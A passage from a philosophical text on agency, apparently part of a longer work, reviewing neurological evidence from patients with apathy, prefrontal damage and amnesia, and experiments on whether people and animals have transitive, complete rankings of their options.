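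How she should use the hour depends on how much it adds. If the colleague already had a 0.95 chance of finishing without help, the hour could add at most 5, and she should give him the project and take the hour off. Someone with special regard for her future self might hesitate, but on Perry's account she has no reason to unless it matters to her that she is the one who finishes.

It is doubtful whether this derived concern counts as special regard. It leads the researcher to favour her future self over other people in most cases, because her future self will usually know her work best and want to continue it. But she would do the same for anyone else in that position, just as someone who favours the nearest doctor would have the same reason to favour another doctor who lived as close.

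Derived concern also leaves out much of what people feel about their future. Suppose the researcher will finish her last project on Friday and be in great pain on Saturday. The pain won't hinder her work, but most people would still dread it. The man who is indifferent to future Tuesdays seems strange because he doesn't dread pain that will fall on a Tuesday, even though his projects may not suffer as a result.

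According to Bělohrad, Mark Johnston thinks that special concern for one's future self needs no further justification. It is natural and reasonable, like caring about a friend for the friend's own sake. Johnston imagines a machine that makes perfect replicas of astronauts for a voyage from which nobody will return. The machine leaves each original slightly confused and forgetful, so the replica has more of the astronaut's earlier memories and abilities than the original does. Johnston would still strongly prefer that his replica be sent instead of him. Bělohrad agrees that this preference is natural, but points out that natural concern gives little guidance in unclear cases, such as when someone diagnosed with dementia has to decide what should happen to the person she will become.

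If Johnston is right about what people would prefer, they have a special regard for themselves that does not come from their projects. But the projects can succeed without this regard, which may even hinder them. An astronaut who cared only about finishing her work on Earth would have a reason to leave that work to the replica and board the ship herself.

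## Evidence from patients with brain damage

Most of the agents discussed so far, such as the man who turns on radios and the self-torturer, are imaginary. Neurologists have studied real people who, after brain damage, lost much of their motivation, became less steady in their choices or could no longer imagine their own future. Each of these losses bears on one of the three claims.

A single patient who wanted nothing and still cooked himself dinner would refute the claim that agency requires pro-attitudes. A patient who wants nothing and does nothing is weaker evidence for the claim, even about human beings, because a stroke may have destroyed neighbouring but independent systems for wanting and acting. No number of such patients could rule out a creature with a different kind of brain that acts without wanting anything.

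### Patients who act only when prompted

A man known as Mr. M nearly drowned because he stopped swimming. He told his family that he "just didn't want to swim anymore", according to Scientific American's *Drowning Mr. M*. The neurologist Dominique Laplane first described such behaviour in Paris in 1981. Neurologists now have several names for the condition, including auto-activation deficit, psychic akinesia and athymhormia.

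Laplane, Baulac and colleagues (1984), in *Pure psychic akinesia with bilateral lesions of basal ganglia*, described three patients who had recovered from brain illnesses caused by toxins. Scans showed damage to the basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain that help to select and start actions. The damage was on both sides, mainly in the globus pallidus. The patients had normal intelligence and few or no problems with movement, yet did very little of their own accord. The inertia lifted when someone stimulated them. Laplane and Dubois (2001), in *Auto-Activation Deficit*, add that such patients typically say their minds are empty without stimulation. The improvement is temporary, according to *Fronto-Subcortical Circuits for Cognition and Motivation*, and long-term studies have found no significant recovery in what patients do unprompted.

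Levy and Dubois, in *Apathy and the functional anatomy of the prefrontal cortex-basal ganglia circuits*, distinguish auto-activation deficit from a kind of apathy in which people have trouble working out a plan of action. They consider auto-activation deficit the most severe kind, and trace most cases to damage to the inner part of the globus pallidus on both sides of the brain. On their account, which *Cognitive, Emotional, and Auto-Activation Dimensions of Apathy in Parkinson's Disease* summarises, the basal ganglia normally amplify a signal that helps the frontal cortex select thoughts and actions. This could explain why prompting works. A passing thought of lunch may be too weak to get a patient out of his chair, but a call to the table may be enough.

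Patients with akinetic mutism do even less. They appear awake but hardly move or speak. *Unique Presentation of Akinetic Mutism and Coexisting Thyroid Storm Relating to Stroke* (Kurukumbi, Dang and colleagues, 2014) describes a 48-year-old woman who had strokes on both sides of the brain, in the areas supplied by the anterior cerebral arteries. She could move her eyes but did not respond to spoken or visual commands. *Differential Diagnosis and Management of Incomplete Locked-In Syndrome after Traumatic Brain Injury* reports that in a study of eight stroke patients with akinetic mutism, the damage was most often in the frontal lobe. Damage to the globus pallidus can also cause the condition, as in a patient described in *A Case of Bilateral Globus Pallidus Infarction Onset With Mental Disorder*. So prompting may fail in one patient and succeed in another with damage to the same structure.

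Some patients with akinetic mutism show no sign of wanting anything, yet still swat a fly or answer a ringing telephone. These patients are not counterexamples to the attitude claim. A ringing telephone may set off a habit so ingrained that picking up the receiver is hardly an intentional action. If a patient swats a fly intentionally, she presumably wants to be rid of it, which is a pro-attitude.

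Akinetic mutism can also disappear. *Reversible Akinetic Mutism after Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Haemorrhage* describes two patients who developed the condition after bleeding around the brain and recovered rapidly. Scans showed no permanent damage to the cingulate gyri, the part of the frontal lobes that doctors often associate with the condition. The systems these patients needed for acting had apparently stopped working temporarily, without being destroyed.

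### Whether these patients lack wants or only the power to start

A patient who never goes out may have lost interest in seeing his friends, or he may still want to see them but be unable to start doing things. Only the first explanation would support the view that people stop acting because they stop wanting things.

Some patients seem to be of the second kind. *Neurobehavioral Initiation and Motivation Problems After Acquired Brain Injury* describes people who talk about their plans and often know what they want to do, but lack the drive to begin. Shugar, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) compare auto-activation deficit to the freezing that affects some people with Parkinson's disease, whose feet seem to stick to the floor when they try to walk. They think thoughts can fail to start in a similar way.

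But people with auto-activation deficit also tend to lose interest in things they used to enjoy, and many show little emotion. *Athymhormia and Disorders of Motivation in Basal Ganglia Disease* therefore treats the condition as a disorder of motivation, and criticises neurologists for reducing motivation either to a general level of activation or to purely cognitive processes. A patient's own description may not settle the matter. Mr. M said he acted as he did because he didn't want to swim, but he also said he didn't know what had been wrong with him, and he may have been looking for an explanation afterwards.

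*Disconnecting force from money* reports an experiment designed to separate wanting something from starting to act. Researchers compared thirteen patients with auto-activation deficit, all with damage to the basal ganglia on both sides of the brain, with thirteen people with Parkinson's disease who were not taking medication. In one task, participants squeezed a handgrip as hard as instructed. In another, they could win different amounts of money depending on how hard they squeezed. The researchers also measured skin conductance, which rises when people sweat and indicates emotional arousal.

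The patients with auto-activation deficit and those with Parkinson's disease did equally well when told how hard to squeeze, and the money affected their skin conductance to a similar degree. But only the patients with Parkinson's disease squeezed harder for larger sums. The researchers concluded that the damage in the patients with auto-activation deficit had disconnected their evaluation of rewards from the force of their movements.

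Whether these patients wanted the larger sums depends on what a desire is. They apparently did not want a larger sum more than a smaller one if a desire is a disposition to pursue something, but they may well have if it is a tendency to feel pleasure or displeasure, as Strawson suggests. Sinhababu's account is harder to apply, because he thinks that desires both motivate people and affect what they feel, and the patients seem to have had only the feelings. He could say that their desires were intact but that the damage kept those desires from motivating them as usual. The evidence for feelings is also limited, since skin conductance measures arousal but not whether it is pleasant.

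The patients' response to instructions is as important as their indifference to the size of the reward. They matched their grip to the force requested, so they had a goal, even if it was only to do what the researchers asked. That goal is a pro-attitude in the weakest sense of the term. If the patients felt nothing about following the instructions, they would resemble Quinn's man with the radios and be a counterexample to accounts on which every pro-attitude involves feeling. The experiment did not test whether they felt anything about following them, because it linked skin conductance only to the money.

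### Treating apathy with dopamine

The strongest evidence that wanting and acting depend on each other in humans comes from a patient who recovered both. *Dopamine reverses reward insensitivity in apathy following globus pallidus lesions* (Adam, Leff and colleagues, 2013) describes KD, a 41-year-old man whose strokes had damaged the inner part of the globus pallidus on both sides. He had been outgoing, but after the strokes he spent most of the day at home waiting for his flatmates to come back and cook. He lost his job and did not get round to claiming unemployment benefit. He had loved music, yet after moving flats he never set up his music system, because he "couldn't be bothered". He was not depressed, and three neurologists found nothing wrong with his movements.

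In one test, KD watched a light turn from red to amber to green, then had to look at a target. The sooner he looked after the light turned green, the more money he won, but looking before it turned green cost him 10 pence. An eye movement takes about a fifth of a second to start, so to win large sums he had to plan the movement before the light changed and risk a fine. Healthy volunteers moved early or anticipated the green light on 42 per cent of trials, while KD did so on 8 per cent. He won an average of 14 pence a trial, compared with 18 pence for the volunteers.

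In a second test, a target appeared on the left or the right, and KD could win money on only one side. This side changed from time to time without warning. The table shows the average time people took to start moving their eyes, in milliseconds.

| Person and treatment | To the paying side | To the other side |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy volunteers | 206 | 219 |
| KD before treatment | 235 | 236 |
| KD an hour after one dose of levodopa | 211 | 238 |
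| KD on ropinirole | 183 | 208 |

Levodopa is a drug that the brain turns into dopamine, which makes people more responsive to rewards, among other effects. An hour after his first dose, KD looked faster towards the rewarded side. After several months he stopped taking levodopa, and four weeks later he no longer looked significantly faster towards that side. Adam and colleagues then gave him ropinirole, which acts directly on dopamine receptors. He became more talkative and more interested in what was going on around him, and found a job. His score on a measure of apathy fell from 8 out of 12 to 4, which is within the normal range. In the traffic-light test he now won 27 pence a trial, as much as the best of the healthy volunteers.

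Practice alone cannot explain these results, since KD lost most of the improvement when he stopped taking the drug. In the traffic-light test he might have held back at first because he disliked risk, but the second test involved no fines. Adam and colleagues suggest that insensitivity to reward was an important part of his apathy. Still, KD is a single patient, and dopamine might have separately restored his interest in rewards and his ability to start things. He also never lacked pro-attitudes altogether, since he waited for dinner and completed hundreds of trials when the researchers asked him to.

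Larger studies of Parkinson's disease support the same conclusion. According to *Reward sensitivity and action in Parkinson's disease patients with and without apathy*, apathetic patients are less willing than other patients to make a physical effort for a reward, especially a small one, and dopamine treatment makes them more willing. *Reward sensitivity deficits modulated by dopamine are associated with apathy* mentions the possibility that dopamine makes effort seem less burdensome. If so, an apathetic person might want a reward as much as anyone else but find it too much trouble to get. KD's behaviour with his music system fits this explanation, since he could have still liked music but found connecting the speakers too much effort.

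### Choosing after damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex

Evidence on the ranking claim comes mainly from patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower middle part of the frontal lobes. Activity there tends to follow how much people value the things they are offered. In 1985 Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described a patient known as EVR, who had lost this region on both sides after surgeons removed a tumour. He remained highly intelligent, but he could not keep a job, lost his savings in a business venture, and divorced. Choosing a restaurant could take him hours. He compared the seating, menu and atmosphere of each one, drove past to see how busy it was, and still could not decide.

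People can choose without ranking their options, as Simon's tenant does when she takes the first flat that meets her requirements. So a missing ranking would not by itself explain why EVR could not choose a restaurant. He may have had difficulty because he never stopped comparing them. Restaurants also differ in many ways, and *Under construction* (Vaidya and Fellows, 2020) reviews evidence that the ventromedial region and other parts of the frontal lobes are important for valuing such options. EVR might have had clear opinions about menus and seating but been unable to combine them into a preference between whole restaurants. Thoma's distinction between attitudes to features and preferences between options allows for this.

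Later researchers tested whether such patients choose consistently. Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah (2007) found that people with ventromedial damage were less consistent than others even in simple choices without risk. Nathalie Camille and colleagues (2011) gave patients a revealed-preference test like the shopper's, in which they chose between bundles of goods. *The neural computation of inconsistent choice behavior* cites research showing that patients with medial prefrontal damage fail this test, and violate transitivity, more often than people without such damage.

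These patients plainly act, so they are counterexamples to the no-cycles version of the ranking claim if their preferences are cyclical. Their preferences seem cyclical, but the patients may instead have changed their minds between choices, as Lewis supposed Karl did. If they make each choice only once, we cannot tell by counting cycles whether they changed their minds.

In *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences*, Yu, Dana and Kable (2022) therefore had people make the same choices repeatedly. They tested thirteen patients with ventromedial damage, ten with damage elsewhere in the frontal lobes, and twenty healthy people. Each choice was between two artworks, two brands of chocolate bar or two gambles. Each category had five items, which made ten pairs, and every pair came up fifteen times.

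The researchers asked whether the choices fitted a model in which a person has a transitive ranking each time she chooses, though not always the same one. The model limits how often she can choose each item. Suppose she takes A over B 90 per cent of the time and B over C 90 per cent of the time. Then B is above A in 10 per cent of her rankings, and C is above B in 10 per cent. In at least 80 per cent, A is above B and B is above C, so A is also above C. She should therefore take A over C at least 80 per cent of the time. In general, if P(A, B) is how often she takes A over B, the model requires that

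P(A, C) ≥ P(A, B) + P(B, C) − 1.

Someone with fixed circular preferences would break this rule, because P(A, B) and P(B, C) would be close to 1 and P(A, C) close to 0. The researchers tested each person separately in each category. They also counted cycles in another set of choices that people made only once.

| Group | People | Cyclical choices | Significant violations of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
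| Ventromedial damage | 13 | 9.9% | 0 of 39 tests |
| Other frontal damage | 10 | 9.1% | 1 of 30 tests |
| No damage | 20 | 5.7% | 5 of 60 tests |

As in earlier studies, the patients with ventromedial damage made more cyclical choices than healthy people, but no patient's choices significantly violated the model. Yu and colleagues also fitted a second model to people's choices and reaction times, and estimated that these patients' decisions were more variable than those of either comparison group. They conclude that the damage makes preferences less stable but not cyclical. If so, these patients are a much weaker counterexample to the no-cycles version than they seemed.

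The explanation does not account for the patients with damage elsewhere in the frontal lobes. They made nearly as many cyclical choices, but the second model did not show that their decisions were unusually variable. So unstable preferences may not be the only cause of cycles.

Passing the test also doesn't show that someone has a ranking. A person who tossed a coin every time would pass, because the rule would require her to choose A over C at least 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 0 per cent of the time. Two patients who made significantly more cyclical choices than healthy people illustrate this. When we order the five artworks by how often a patient chose them, one patient chose the higher of each pair only 53 to 73 per cent of the time, which is hard to distinguish from tossing a coin. The other patient chose almost as evenly among four of the artworks but rejected the fifth at least 93 per cent of the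 time. This patient clearly ranked the fifth artwork last, but may not have ranked the other four at all.

Some of what Yu and colleagues call variable preferences could therefore be gaps. They selected artworks and chocolate bars that people value about equally, so someone could easily have picked between two of them without preferring either. One could look for gaps by improving an option slightly, as in the example of the job offers. If a patient still chose two gambles equally often after one became worth a few pence more, that would suggest a gap, though a rough tie could produce the same result.

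Unstable preferences do not stop people from choosing. According to *Economic and social values in the brain*, inconsistency after ventromedial damage is small when researchers find it at all, and patients still make decisions readily. This makes EVR's hours of deliberation look unusual. Damage to the region can improve some decisions. Manohar, Lockwood and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced decision bias and more rational decision making*, studied seventeen people with medial prefrontal damage on one side and one with ventromedial damage on both. The participants learned which of two options was more likely to win, and then bet on the result. Their previous bet influenced the next one in healthy people, but less so in the patients.

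### Choosing for a future one cannot imagine

The third group of patients have severe amnesia. The best known is KC, who suffered extensive brain damage in a motorcycle accident, including to both hippocampi, which are important for remembering one's own experiences. KC knew facts about his life, such as where he had gone to school, but could not recall any event as something he had lived through. He could not imagine future events either. When the psychologist Endel Tulving asked what he would be doing the next day, KC didn't know, and described his state of mind as blank.

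If people care about their future because they can picture themselves in it, KC should have cared very little about his. Kwan, Craver and colleagues (2011), in *Future decision-making without episodic mental time travel*, tested this by asking him to choose between smaller sums of money now and larger sums later. In one such test, described in Kwan (2015), *Individuals with amnesia are not stuck in time*, a participant might first choose between $1,000 now and $2,000 in a year. If she prefers to wait, the immediate sum is raised for the next choice, and if not, it is lowered. After six choices, the researchers can estimate which sum now is worth as much to her as $2,000 in a year. They repeat this for delays from a week to ten years. The sums are hypothetical, but studies comparing hypothetical with real rewards have found no systematic difference.

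KC valued money less the longer he would have to wait for it. Craver, Kwan and colleagues (2014), in *Individuals with episodic amnesia are not stuck in time*, report that his results were statistically indistinguishable from those of 18 healthy people of similar age. He did not take the money now almost every time, as he might have if the future meant nothing to him, or always choose the larger sum, as he might have if the delay meant nothing to him. On a questionnaire about attitudes to time, he scored in the lowest one per cent for living for present pleasure. He also understood that he could change the future but not the past.

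Kwan extended the research to six people with amnesia, including KC, and twenty healthy people. Five of the six had damage to the hippocampus or nearby areas, and the sixth had had a stroke in the thalamus. She gave the amnesic participants a word and asked them to describe an event that might happen to them. Most gave far fewer details than healthy people did, though one was at the low end of the normal range. Yet all six took delays into account when choosing between sums of money.

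Imagination may still influence such choices. Healthy people become more willing to wait for money if they first imagine something they will be doing at the time. *Cueing the personal future to reduce discounting in intertemporal choice*, by Kwan, Craver and colleagues, tested whether this effect depends on imagining the event in detail. Most of the amnesic participants also became more willing to wait, although they described the future poorly. Other researchers have found no such effect in people with amnesia. Kwan also found that people with milder amnesia imagined the future better when she gave them specific, personally meaningful cues, so some may have been able to imagine more than they did in the single-word test.

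These results count against the view that people must picture their own future to value it. They do not refute the future-self claim, because KC did value his future, but they show little about whether his regard for it was special. He could have chosen the larger sum because he knew that money would be useful to whoever received it. A better test would also have offered him choices about money for a stranger. If he had waited equally long on the stranger's behalf, he would have had concern for the future without special regard for himself.

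The research provides even less evidence about lasting preferences. KC made each choice in moments, so it showed only that he had a present preference about the future. Someone with amnesia might form the same preference again every morning, like the writer who reads her notes, and so make progress on a long project. To find out whether this happens, researchers would have to follow a patient through such a project, not just through a series of choices about money.

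Ventromedial patients show the reverse pattern in some respects. In a gambling task that Antoine Bechara and colleagues introduced in 1994, these patients kept choosing from decks of cards that lost them money overall. *Decision making in frontotemporal dementia* explains that the researchers then reversed the order, so that losses came immediately and gains came later. Healthy people learned to choose the decks that paid off in the long run, while the patients again chose badly. Their choices therefore seemed to depend on immediate results rather than on a general attraction to gains or indifference to losses. Several later studies found that such patients were unusually unwilling to wait for larger rewards. According to Rosenbaum, Halilova and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal Construal Effects Are Independent of Episodic Future Thought*, it is unclear whether these patients fail to consider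 the future or consider it but cannot work out what it is worth to them.

The two kinds of damage may also affect different parts of imagining one's future. In an experiment described by MindBlog (2015), five patients with damage to both sides of the medial prefrontal cortex and six with damage to both sides of the hippocampus described real and imagined events. The hippocampal patients gave few details but included themselves in the events as much as healthy people did, while the prefrontal patients gave plenty of details but said less about themselves. If concern for one's future depends on seeing oneself in it but not on vivid detail, this could explain why the hippocampal patients choose normally and the ventromedial patients do not. But the evidence is mixed, since other studies have found that ventromedial patients also give few details.

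Rosenbaum and colleagues studied another difference in how people think about the near and distant future. People tend to think about how they will do something when it is tomorrow, and about why they will do it when it is next year. Asked about making a list, for example, they might choose "writing things down" for tomorrow and "getting organized" for next year. The researchers tested eight patients with damage to the hippocampus or connected areas, thirteen with ventromedial damage, and 57 people without brain damage. Most of the patients showed the usual tendency, even though they had trouble imagining future events. Some of those with ventromedial damage did not, and the researchers suggest this may be because they have difficulty forming and keeping intentions.

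That suggestion bears on the lasting-preference claim, because a person who cannot keep an intention has to rely on her preferences to bring her back to a project. EVR had the intelligence for his work but could not hold a job, as we would expect if he lacked both lasting intentions and steady preferences. A patient whose preferences kept changing, but who stuck to her plans and finished a long project, would be a counterexample to the claim. Ventromedial patients have unusually variable preferences, but their difficulty with intentions may prevent them from sticking to their plans and finishing such a project.

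## Experiments on whether people and animals rank their options

Even the people without brain damage in Yu and colleagues' experiment made cyclical choices about 6 per cent of the time. Inconsistent choices can have several explanations. Suppose a woman chooses gamble A over gamble B, and later B over A. She may prefer A and have made a mistake the second time, which psychologists call noise. Her ranking may have changed. She may be indifferent and have chosen arbitrarily. She may like to vary her choices, as people spread their savings between banks. Or she may have no ranking of A and B at all. Early experiments could not distinguish between these explanations, but some later ones can.

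### Tversky's gambles

The psychologist Amos Tversky started from a rule that produces cycles. In Tversky (1969), *Intransitivity of Preferences*, an employer chooses the applicant with the higher IQ score, unless the difference is so small that it may mean nothing, in which case she chooses the one with more experience. Say she ignores differences of up to 3 points, and three applicants score 120, 122 and 124 and have six, four and two years of experience, respectively. She chooses the first over the second and the second over the third because they have more experience, but the third over the first because the third scores 4 points higher.

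To find out whether people really choose like this, Tversky designed five gambles.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7 in 24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8 in 24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9 in 24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10 in 24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11 in 24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Each gamble was on a card that gave the prize in figures but showed the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc. This made a 25-cent difference in the prize easy to see, but not a difference of one twenty-fourth in the chance of winning. Tversky expected some people to choose the larger prize when two gambles were next to each other in the table, and the better chance when they were far apart.

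Tversky invited 18 Harvard undergraduates to a preliminary session and kept the eight whose choices fitted this pattern. They came back once a week for five weeks and chose between each pair of gambles 20 times. Tversky counted a student as preferring whichever gamble he chose more than half the time. Six of the eight had circular preferences, and a statistical test indicated that for five of them the cycles were not due to chance alone. One student chose a over b 75 per cent of the time, b over c 85 per cent, c over d 80 per cent and d over e 85 per cent, but chose e over a 85 per cent of the time. Another explained that he chose the larger prize when the chances of winning were close, and the better chance when they were further apart. When Tversky explained transitivity to the students, they were almost certain that their own preferences were transitive.

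Tversky selected his participants, so we can't use the experiment to estimate how common cycles are. He wanted to know only whether reliable cycles occur at all, and the selection matters little for that question because he tested the eight students on new choices. He also gave a single session to another 36 students, and 13 of them met the same criterion. Only six did when he made the differences in probability larger, as we would expect if the cycles depend on people ignoring small differences.

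### Whether the cycles are only variable choices

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober show in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011) how someone who always has a transitive ranking can look as if she does not. A doctoral student meets his adviser three times a week and each time offers her a choice between two of three places (the alumni centre, the library and the coffee shop). Over many meetings, she chooses the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each two-thirds of the time. She always prefers the nearer place, but she teaches in a different building each day, so her ranking changes from day to day while remaining transitive.

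| Day | Nearest | Next | Furthest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Alumni centre | Library | Coffee shop |
| Wednesday | Library | Coffee shop | Alumni centre |
| Friday | Coffee shop | Alumni centre | Library |

By Tversky's measure, the adviser has circular preferences, even though her preferences are not circular on any single day. Regenwetter and colleagues therefore used a test that sets a minimum for how often someone whose rankings change but are always transitive chooses A over C. Yu and colleagues later applied the same test to patients.

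Only one of Tversky's eight students failed the test significantly. The student who took e over a 85 per cent of the time took a over d 45 per cent of the time and d over e 85 per cent, so he should have taken a over e at least 30 per cent of the time, or 6 times in 20. He did so 3 times, but his shortfalls taken together were small enough to be chance. The student who failed took a over d 60 per cent of the time and d over e every time, so he should have taken a over e at least 12 times in 20. He did so 5 times. Iverson and Falmagne had already corrected an error in Tversky's statistics in 1985, which left only one of his cycles significant.

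Regenwetter and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students. They raised the prizes to match inflation and added two more sets of gambles, one with equal average winnings and one with prizes such as sandwiches and film rentals. Each student made 818 choices, including fillers meant to stop them from remembering earlier answers. Two of the 54 tests showed significant violations, both by the same student.

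Someone with fixed circular preferences would normally fail the test, but she would pass if she made mistakes often enough. Suppose she prefers the alumni centre to the library, the library to the coffee shop and the coffee shop to the alumni centre, but mistakenly picks the option she likes less one time in three. Her choices would have exactly the same frequencies as the adviser's.

To measure how often people choose by mistake, Birnbaum and Schmidt (2009), in *Testing transitivity in choice under risk*, presented the same choice more than once and counted reversals. They allowed for each person to have their own pattern of preferences, circular or not, and found that few people repeated a circular one. Their results were compatible with everyone having transitive preferences.

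Researchers can also time people's choices, since people tend to decide faster when they clearly prefer one option. In *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024) developed a method that combines response times with how often people choose each option. They applied it to two datasets and concluded that a substantial proportion of the violations of transitivity came from genuinely circular preferences, which no model with transitive preferences and noise could explain.

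Researchers still dispute what Tversky's gambles show. Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024), in *Violations of transitive preference*, reanalysed his data and four replications using models in which people compare gambles one feature at a time. A model that predicts cycles in Tversky's sense fitted best for two-thirds of the participants about whom these models made predictions. Ranyard and colleagues also report that, in earlier Bayesian analyses of the replications, the choices of about a quarter of participants were strong evidence against the explanation that fits the adviser, in which a transitive ranking changes from one choice to the next. That is a larger share than Regenwetter and colleagues found with a different kind of statistics, but it isn't an estimate for people in general, because some experiments used selected participants and all used gambles designed to produce cycles.

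Some people probably have circular preferences about some options, but most people's choices in these experiments can be explained without them. Even a few such people challenge the version of the ranking claim that rules out cycles, since Tversky's student knew what he was doing and could say why he took each gamble.

### Consistency and wealth

Economists have tested much larger groups with choices that were not designed to induce mistakes. For *Who Is (More) Rational?* (2014), Choi, Kariv and colleagues recruited 1,182 members of a panel of Dutch households and asked each to make 25 decisions. In each decision, the participant divided tokens between a blue account and a red one, one of which was then chosen at random to pay out. The available combinations changed each time. In one round, for example, a participant might be offered 100 blue tokens, 50 red tokens, or any proportional mixture,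 giving up two blue tokens for each red one.

The researchers scored the decisions with Afriat's index, which is 1 for someone whose choices never conflict. The average was about 0.88, so removing the conflicts would mean ignoring waste of about 12 per cent of a typical participant's budget. Scores varied widely. Choi and colleagues report in their working paper that men, younger people, and people with higher incomes and more education scored better. Among people with similar incomes, education and families, a score one standard deviation higher went with 15 to 19 per cent more household wealth. This figure changed little when the researchers allowed for past income, risk tolerance and personality.

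Perhaps people who choose consistently manage their money better. But experience handling money might also make people both richer and better at the task, and the experiment can't rule that out.

A high score does not show that someone's ranking serves her well, either. A participant who put everything into the blue account in every round would score 1, because her choices fit a ranking on which only blue tokens matter. When red tokens were half the price of blue ones, she could have had the same chance of winning twice as much by choosing red. A low score, like the shopper's 0.8, may come from gaps as well as from mistakes. The experiment does show that people with quite inconsistent choices can make 25 decisions in a row, and that they also have households and savings, though smaller ones.

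### Asking the same question twice in a row

If a participant changes her answer when a question comes up again an hour later, she may have forgotten what she said or changed her mind. In *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization* (2015), the economists Marina Agranov and Pietro Ortoleva made both explanations less likely by repeating questions one after another and telling participants that they were doing so. A large majority still changed their answers, 71 per cent according to a later overview, *Revealed Preferences for Randomization* (2022). Nearly all the changes were on hard questions, where neither option was clearly better.

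People are unlikely to forget an answer within seconds, so many of these participants were probably varying their answers on purpose. They might have been indifferent, liked variety, or been unable to rank the options. To test for indifference, Agranov and Ortoleva (2023), in *Ranges of Randomization*, gave people a list of choices in which one option stayed the same and the other improved from row to row. In one list, participants chose between a certain sum of money and an even chance of $20 or nothing, and in each row they could also leave the decision to chance.

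Someone with a complete ranking can be indifferent in at most one row of that list. If $7 is as good to her as the gamble, $8 is better and $6 is worse. But most people randomised in most of the questions, and did so over what the researchers call "very large" ranges of values, so indifference can't explain their choices.

A taste for mixtures could still explain the choice to toss a coin. If a participant tosses a coin between $7 and the gamble, she has a half chance of $7, a quarter chance of $20 and a quarter chance of nothing. She may prefer this to either $7 or the gamble, as a hedge. Her ranking would then have no gaps, but it would violate von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom, which implies that a mixture of two unequally ranked options ranks between them.

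Recent experiments try to distinguish hedging from gaps in preferences. Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025), in *Difficult Decisions*, worked out which answers people could give if they had complete preferences of several broad kinds, including some that allow hedging, and treated any other answers as evidence of a gap. When people's choices did not fit standard expected-utility theory, the more flexible models of complete preferences often failed to explain them too. Halevy and colleagues conclude that indifference, hedging and inability to rank all lead people to randomise. Adeney, in *Motivating Mixtures*, also designed an experiment to separate these explanations, but found that hedging and gaps accounted for only a small proportion of cases. Most cases fitted a model in which choice itself has a random element.

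### Letting people decline to rank

Most of the experiments so far made people choose one option or the other. Regenwetter and colleagues point out that this makes the data look complete, since even someone who doesn't rank the options has to pick one. Experimenters can fix this simply by letting people decline to choose.

In *Choice, deferral, and consistency*, Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues (2022) offered real goods to two groups. One group had to choose, while the other could pay a small cost to put off the choice. Someone who was merely indifferent would have no reason to pay, because she could take either item and lose nothing. Many people still deferred, and for most of them a model with incomplete preferences fitted better than one with a complete ranking.

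When people in this second group did choose, their choices were generally more consistent than those of people who had to choose. We would expect this if gaps cause inconsistency, because people who may defer can skip the pairs they cannot rank. But they would also skip the pairs they found most tiring or were most afraid of getting wrong, where random error would cause the most inconsistency. So the payment is better evidence of gaps than the gain in consistency is, though it may only show that some people dislike deciding.

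The experiment in *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021) let participants take several items from the same set. Someone who is indifferent between two goods can show this by taking both, whereas an experiment that forces a single choice hides the tie. A person with a gap in their ranking might also take both, since neither good is worse than the other, but slightly improving one of the goods would distinguish the two cases, as in the example of the job offers. Models with stable preferences, with or without ties and gaps, explained the choices of nearly 60 per cent of participants well, and the preferences in these models often included ties.

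The most direct way to find out whether people rank their options is to ask them, but it is hard to give them a reason to answer honestly, because someone who says "I can't rank these" still has to receive something. In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, Nielsen and Rigotti (2022) used people's answers about monetary gambles to estimate their preferences and based payments on the estimates, so participants gained by answering accurately. About 40 per cent said at least once that they could not rank a pair, though they seldom did so. Participants were more inconsistent and reversed their preferences more often when they had to choose.

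*Revealed preferences under uncertainty* (2019) reports a similar figure for choices involving unknown probabilities. About half the participants chose as people with incomplete preferences would, and neither mistakes nor blurred judgements of indifference explained the pattern. These figures conflict with Adeney's less than they seem to, because they count people and his count observations. For example, if 40 per cent of people leave one pair in twenty unranked, only 2 per cent of all pairs are unranked.

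The designs differ in what they can exclude.

| Design | What it helps to exclude | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating a question at once and saying so | Forgetting, changing one's mind | Indifference, a wish to randomise, a gap |
| Offering a coin toss while one option improves | Indifference | A wish to randomise, a gap |
| Charging people to defer | Indifference | A gap, a dislike of deciding |
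| Comparing answers with what any hedger could give | Indifference, the kinds of hedging modelled | A gap, noise |

No single experimental design rules out every other explanation for an apparent gap in someone's ranking. But without gaps, each experiment would need a different explanation, so the simplest account is that many people have a few. If so, the claim that agents rank all their options is false, since these people are ordinary agents.

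Nielsen and Rigotti's experiment also bears on the momentary version, on which an agent must prefer the option she takes or be indifferent. Some participants said they could not rank two gambles, but took one when they had to. A defender could say that having to choose made them form a preference, but such a preference should be somewhat stable, and reversals increased when choices were forced.

### Slime mould, worms and starlings

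*Physarum polycephalum*, a slime mould, is a single cell without a brain that creeps towards food and away from light. In *Irrational decision-making in an amoeboid organism*, Latty and Beekman (2010) offered it foods that differed in quality and in how brightly they were lit. Its choices between pairs were transitive. But Scientific American's *Think you're sometimes irrational?* explains that starved slime moulds chose the best food much more often when the researchers added a third food that was worse than the other two. If each food had a fixed value for the organism, adding a worse food should not make it choose the best one more often.

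The slime mould chooses well without assigning fixed values to its options. According to *Thoughts from the forest floor*, a review of research on the species, it consistently chooses the better of two options that differ in one respect. Reid, MacDonald and colleagues (2016) found in *Decision-making without a brain* that it can also solve a version of the two-armed bandit problem, which requires finding out by repeated sampling which of two sources yields more reward.

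The slime mould's choices still reflected a ranking, because the third food changed how strongly it favoured the best one but left the order the same. The organism also probably intends nothing, so it is not a counterexample to a claim about intentional agents. Its behaviour shows only that effective choice does not require consulting a store of fixed values.

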